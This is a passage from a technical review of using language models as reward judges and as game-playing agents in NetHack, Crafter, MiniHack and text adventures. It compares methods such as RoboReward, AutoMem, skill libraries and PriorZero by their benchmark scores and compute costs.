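The value-only column comes from RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that also used Gemini's answers here. All these rates are rough because they come from only 15 games per task, and somewhat inflated because they use the best saved version of each agent. MineCLIP did much worse than in Fan and colleagues' tests, partly because Chen and colleagues left out a training step in which the agent imitates its own best attempts.

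Similarity rewards also remain in use because they are fast. *Reward-Zero (2026)* reports that CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2 seconds for a model that writes captions. In a small test, CLIP's score rose all six times a task went from untouched to finished. Since all six cases involved real progress, the test provides little evidence about false positives, where the score rises without it. The signal was noisier when the important objects were small or partly hidden.

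Larger models still make serious mistakes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots. The models rated how well each robot had carried out an instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Gemini's error ranged from about 0.4 on one set of videos to 1.5 on another. Models released since then may do better.

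Lee and colleagues trained their own models partly on near misses. They paired a video of a successful attempt with an instruction it didn't fulfil, or cut the video off before the end. Leaving these examples out raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45, so training on them clearly helped, unlike training on Huang and colleagues' similar spoiled pairs.

They then used three sources of reward to improve a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task:

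| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues' larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues also found that, in simulation, agents learned more slowly from a model trained to give a yes-or-no verdict than from one trained to rate progress. This does not necessarily conflict with BiMI's replacement of graded similarity with a binary reward, because BiMI rewards each instruction in a long list, so its agent still receives credit for partial progress. Lee and colleagues gave only one reward, at the end of the episode.

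A stricter threshold can still reduce false positives when a yes-or-no verdict is necessary. *VLAW (2026)* reports that Qwen3-VL answered "yes" too often when asked directly whether a robot had succeeded. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removed many of the false positives in 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

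## Language models that play the games themselves

All the methods so far use a separate agent to play, partly because language models used to play these games badly. In NetHack, GPT-4o did much worse in 2024 than small agents trained on another model's preferences. Newer models play much better, so a developer could now skip the reward and let the language model play, perhaps with notes, ready-made skills or training of its own.

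### How BALROG measures progress

BALROG describes the game to the language model in words, and the model answers with a command such as "north". In Crafter, the score is the percentage of the 22 achievements that the model unlocks in a game. MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from parts of NetHack, counts each task as solved or failed, as Epoch AI explains.

In NetHack, the score depends on the deepest dungeon level d and the highest experience level x that the model reaches:

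progress = the larger of p(d) and p(x)

Here p(d) is the share of human players who won after reaching dungeon level d, and p(x) is the same for experience level x. Suppose 2 percent of the people who reach a certain dungeon level win, and 4 percent of those who reach a certain experience level do. A model that reaches both gets the higher figure, 4 percent, as its score. This doesn't mean it has completed 4 percent of the game, and its own chance of winning may be close to zero. The measure probably overstates the progress of a model that rushes down the stairs, since most people at the same depth have a stronger character.

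In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best NetHack result, 1.57 percent, while GPT-4o scored 0.37 percent. In Crafter, GPT-4o scored 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*.

The next table has more recent scores. Most come from the benchmark's leaderboard, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues report in *AUTOMEM* (2026). Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in *GlyphBench* (2026).

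| Model | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 17.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% | 27.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 40.0% | 6.8% (± 3.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 27.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no figure given | 65%, or 85% with a symbol grid | not tested |

The benchmark runs only five games of NetHack by default, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than its predecessor. None of these studies reports a NetHack score for GPT-6 Astra, so the last column is less up to date than the MiniHack column.

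Astra's two MiniHack scores come from tests that differed only in how the researchers presented the game. Presentation mattered much more in the full version of Craftax. There, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 0.3 percent of the maximum reward when it read the game's original text, which lists 99 squares by their coordinates. It earned 3.7 percent from pictures and 11.4 percent when the squares appeared as a grid of symbols. With the grid and the highest reasoning setting, Sol reached 15.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4 percent in the one game that Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran with it. The models also had a structured memory and written advice for each floor, so these scores don't measure their own knowledge alone.

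### AutoMem: better notes, and more than notes

Wu and colleagues tried to improve a much weaker player, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, without retraining the part that chooses its actions. They gave it a folder of text files to search, read and edit during the game. At each step, the model decides what to record about its last action, then looks up what it needs and chooses its next action.

The model's notes disappear at the end of each game, so it can't build on them in the next. Two other language models do the learning from repeated play:

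1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads complete records of the games and rewrites the player's prompts, file layout and supporting code. The new version plays the same games again, and the researchers keep it only if average progress rises.
2. Qwen then plays 100 new games of Crafter, 400 of MiniHack and 50 of NetHack. Claude Opus 4.7 picks out its good decisions about notes, and a copy of Qwen learns to imitate them. This copy manages the files, while the original Qwen still chooses the actions.

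| Version of the player | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent steps only, no files | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| With files | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| After Claude's revisions | 47.3% | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| With training on notes | 51.4% | 30.0% | 1.9% |

In NetHack, the first version kept recording the same squares, which buried the useful notes. Claude changed the map file so that each square had only one entry. This and other changes cut the growth of the notes from 138 to 6 characters per step. Across the three games, the revisions also led to 32 to 65 percent fewer actions that had no effect or moved the character back and forth.

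Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to better memory, but Claude's revisions did much more than improve the notes. In Crafter, Claude added the crafting rules, a checklist of achievements, suggestions for which resource to gather next, and a check that blocked attempts to craft without the materials. In NetHack, it added an instruction to go down whenever the player was on or next to a staircase leading down. These additions probably account for part of the improvement, but the researchers did not test them separately.

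The scores are also probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose between revisions using the same games they report. The gain from training on notes is small compared with the margins of error, and in MiniHack it is one more success in 40 games. The final player scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but the leaderboard result for Opus did not include these revisions.

### Skills, practice and a stronger model

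Cupiał and colleagues programmed 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring the level. A language model picks a skill, and the skill's program enters the keystrokes. The program returns control to the model when it finishes, or earlier if the character loses health or a new enemy comes within reach.

Averaged over 14 language models, progress on BALROG's measure rose from 0.69 percent with single keystrokes to 1.98 percent with skills. These models had no training in the game. The researchers then trained two small ones with PPO, using the change in NetHack's score as the reward. They also tried versions of both that first imitated 1,024 games played by a larger model, using skills only. These are the results for one of the two, Qwen-3.5-4B, next to those of GPT-5:

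| Model | Keystrokes | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, untrained | 0.29% | 1.49% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained on the score | 1.94% | 4.36% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, imitation and then the score | not tested | 5.25% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 1.78% | 4.64% |

GPT-5 started far ahead of the small model, but the small model caught up with practice, whether the models used keystrokes or skills. GPT-5 with keystrokes did only slightly better than the untrained small model with skills. In the early game, practice and a good set of actions can each make up for much of the difference between a small model and a strong one. All the results are very low, though, and GPT-5 played only 32 games with each kind of action.

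Cupiał and colleagues emphasise that training increased the depth reached 7.2 times as much with skills as with keystrokes. On the progress measure, the average gain with skills was only about 1.5 times as large, probably because the models with keystrokes gained experience levels without going much deeper. The comparison also favours skills because one skill can cover many keystrokes, so the models with skills could see much more of the game in the same number of training updates.

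Some of what the models learned was basic. When Llama 3.1 8B could use both skills and keystrokes, training sharply reduced its invalid answers. Skills rose from 41 to 78 percent of its choices in a typical game.

Models seem to improve less reliably when they practice without training. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a card game 30 times. They had the rulebook and could take notes, but they did not improve and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 points.

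GPT-6 Astra can learn a lot within a game, though. It scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose goals the player has to work out by exploring. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and used them to plan. That score required a set-up that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Since the games and models differ, it is unclear whether Astra would also improve over repeated games of Earthborne Rangers.

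### PriorZero: correcting the advice through play

In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) combine a language model's knowledge with a planner that learns from play, to overcome what they call the "prior-dynamics mismatch". The prior is the model's estimate of which actions are reasonable, based on the text it was trained on. It doesn't change with the rules of the particular game, but the agent needs to know what each action does in that game and whether it leads to a reward much later. NetHack's useless helmet is an example of this problem.

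Most of their tests use text adventures, which list the valid actions at each step. The agent chooses one as follows:

1. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B, describes the situation without recommending anything, then gives each valid action a probability.
2. A world model, a network that learns from play to predict the results of actions, gives its own probabilities.
3. The planner averages the two sets and starts a Monte Carlo tree search from them. The search tries out sequences of actions inside the world model and spends more of its attempts on promising ones.
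4. The agent picks an action according to how often the search chose it, and the real result becomes training data.

In one game, the agent kept walking north into an empty closet and back. These were the probabilities for its next move:

| Move | Language model | World model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, into the closet | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.305 |
| West, along the hallway | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.595 |
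| East | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The average is highest for going west, which directs the search out of the loop. The planner uses the language model only for this first move, because later positions in the search are lists of numbers inside the world model, with no text to read.

Experience then corrects the language model. For each action, the training program calculates

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₙ) − v(s₀)

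where r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards of the next n steps and v is the world model's estimate of a position's value. If v(s₀) is 5 and the other terms add up to 7, the action turned out 2 points better than expected, and training makes the language model more likely to suggest it. If A is negative, training makes the suggestion less likely. The world model gets 2,000 updates for every 200 of the language model, so that its estimates are reasonably good before they shape the advice.

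Bad advice from the language model does less damage here than a false positive reward. It can waste part of the search, but the planner still looks for the game's own reward, so the agent gets no reward for an object that only sounds useful.

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, the same planner without a language model, in four text adventures. PriorZero learned much faster in two of them. In Detective, UniZero did well early on, but PriorZero overtook it, and in the long game Zork I, PriorZero also reached a higher final score. They then changed parts of the method:

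| Change | Detective | Zork I |
|---|---|---|
| Never update the language model | Poor final result | Helped early, then levelled off |
| Update it from the start, without alternating | Mediocre | Collapsed |
| Remove the search | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Use a 7-billion-parameter model | Competitive but less stable | Faster and better |

The first row is the most relevant to a judge that never plays. Fixed knowledge helped the agent at first but later held it back. The evidence is limited because each unsuccessful variant had only one run, and the knowledge took the form of suggested actions instead of a reward. Motif's fixed reward still helped after 30 billion steps. PriorZero also gave the fixed suggestions half the weight at the start of every search, and reducing that weight over time might have avoided some of the harm.

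The advantage was small in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. Over 18 levels, PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On one level, whose instructions used phrases such as "next to", PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero 0. That level alone would add 0.05 to the average, more than the whole difference, so PriorZero had little if any overall advantage on the other levels. Xiong and colleagues did not test PriorZero in NetHack or Crafter.

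### Is a separate judge still useful?

None of these studies uses the same task and measure to compare a current language model as a player with an agent trained on Motif's or ONI's reward. GPT-5 with skills reached the Gnomish Mines in 47 percent of games, and MaestroMotif's agent in 46 percent. These figures aren't comparable, because MaestroMotif had instructions to go there, while GPT-5 was playing the general score task with a different set of skills.

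In Crafter, Gemini 3 Pro's 57.3 percent corresponds to 12.6 achievements per game. SGA-ACR, which trains a small agent with a language model's plans and bonuses, earned 11.1 points per game after 1 million steps, or about 11 to 12 achievements. Dreamer earned 11.7 points without a language model. These results allow a rough comparison but not a ranking, because the limits on game length and the information available to the player may differ.

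As language models get better at playing, some tasks no longer need a separate reward. If GPT-6 Astra can solve 85 percent of MiniHack tasks directly, someone who needs only a few solutions has little reason to train another agent. But NetHack is still far from solved, and a language model that trains on it also needs a reward. Cupiał and colleagues used the game's score, which an agent can raise without getting closer to winning. They did not test a reward from a language model, although in principle a language model could judge another language model's play just as it judges a small agent's.

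Stronger models may also make better judges, but the NetHack studies provide little evidence of this. Motif, ONI and MaestroMotif used versions of Llama from 2023 and 2024, and in ONI's setting a larger Llama brought no significant gain. A current model would probably avoid some of the mistakes these older models made, such as recommending an upward staircase as a way deeper into the dungeon. It could still overrate a helmet that the agent has no command for wearing, whereas a model that plays can discover the missing command by trying to put the helmet on. None of these three projects let the judge play a few games before it gave its preferences.

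### What each step costs

At the prices Cupiał and colleagues used, GPT-5 cost $50.41 per game of NetHack when it chose one keystroke at a time. A game lasted at most 5,000 steps, so each step cost at least 1 cent. Skills reduced the cost to $6.44 per game because GPT-5 had to make fewer decisions. At 1 cent per step, the 2 billion steps of an ONI training run would cost $20 million.

The judging methods are much cheaper per step because the language model reads only a tiny fraction of what happens. The next table divides the reported computing time by the number of steps in a training run:

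| Method | GPU time | Steps | GPU seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONI, labels only | about 20 hours | 2 billion | 0.00004 |
| Motif, comparisons only | about 360 hours | 2 billion | 0.0006 |
| PriorZero, all training | about 140 hours | 50,000 | 10 |

The table shows only the rough scale, because the first two rows leave out the agent's own training and the GPUs differ. Reusing Motif's comparisons further reduces the compute they need. PriorZero trains its language model and uses it at every real step, but needs far fewer steps.

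Cost per step matters most when an agent needs a lot of practice. If a GPU costs $2.50 per hour, the labels for one ONI run cost about $50, the same as one GPT-5 game with keystrokes. GPT-5 is probably cheaper for a handful of games, since it needs no training, but a small trained agent is cheaper for thousands because it no longer needs the language model.

Smaller language models narrow this gap. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B with skills cost about 2 cents per game. Training it or Qwen-3.5-4B took less than a day on eight GPUs, or at most 192 GPU hours, which is less than Motif needed for its comparisons alone. Those models learned from the game's score, so the figure includes no compute for a judge. It also excludes the work of the people who had already written their knowledge into the 78 skills that Cupiał and colleagues used.
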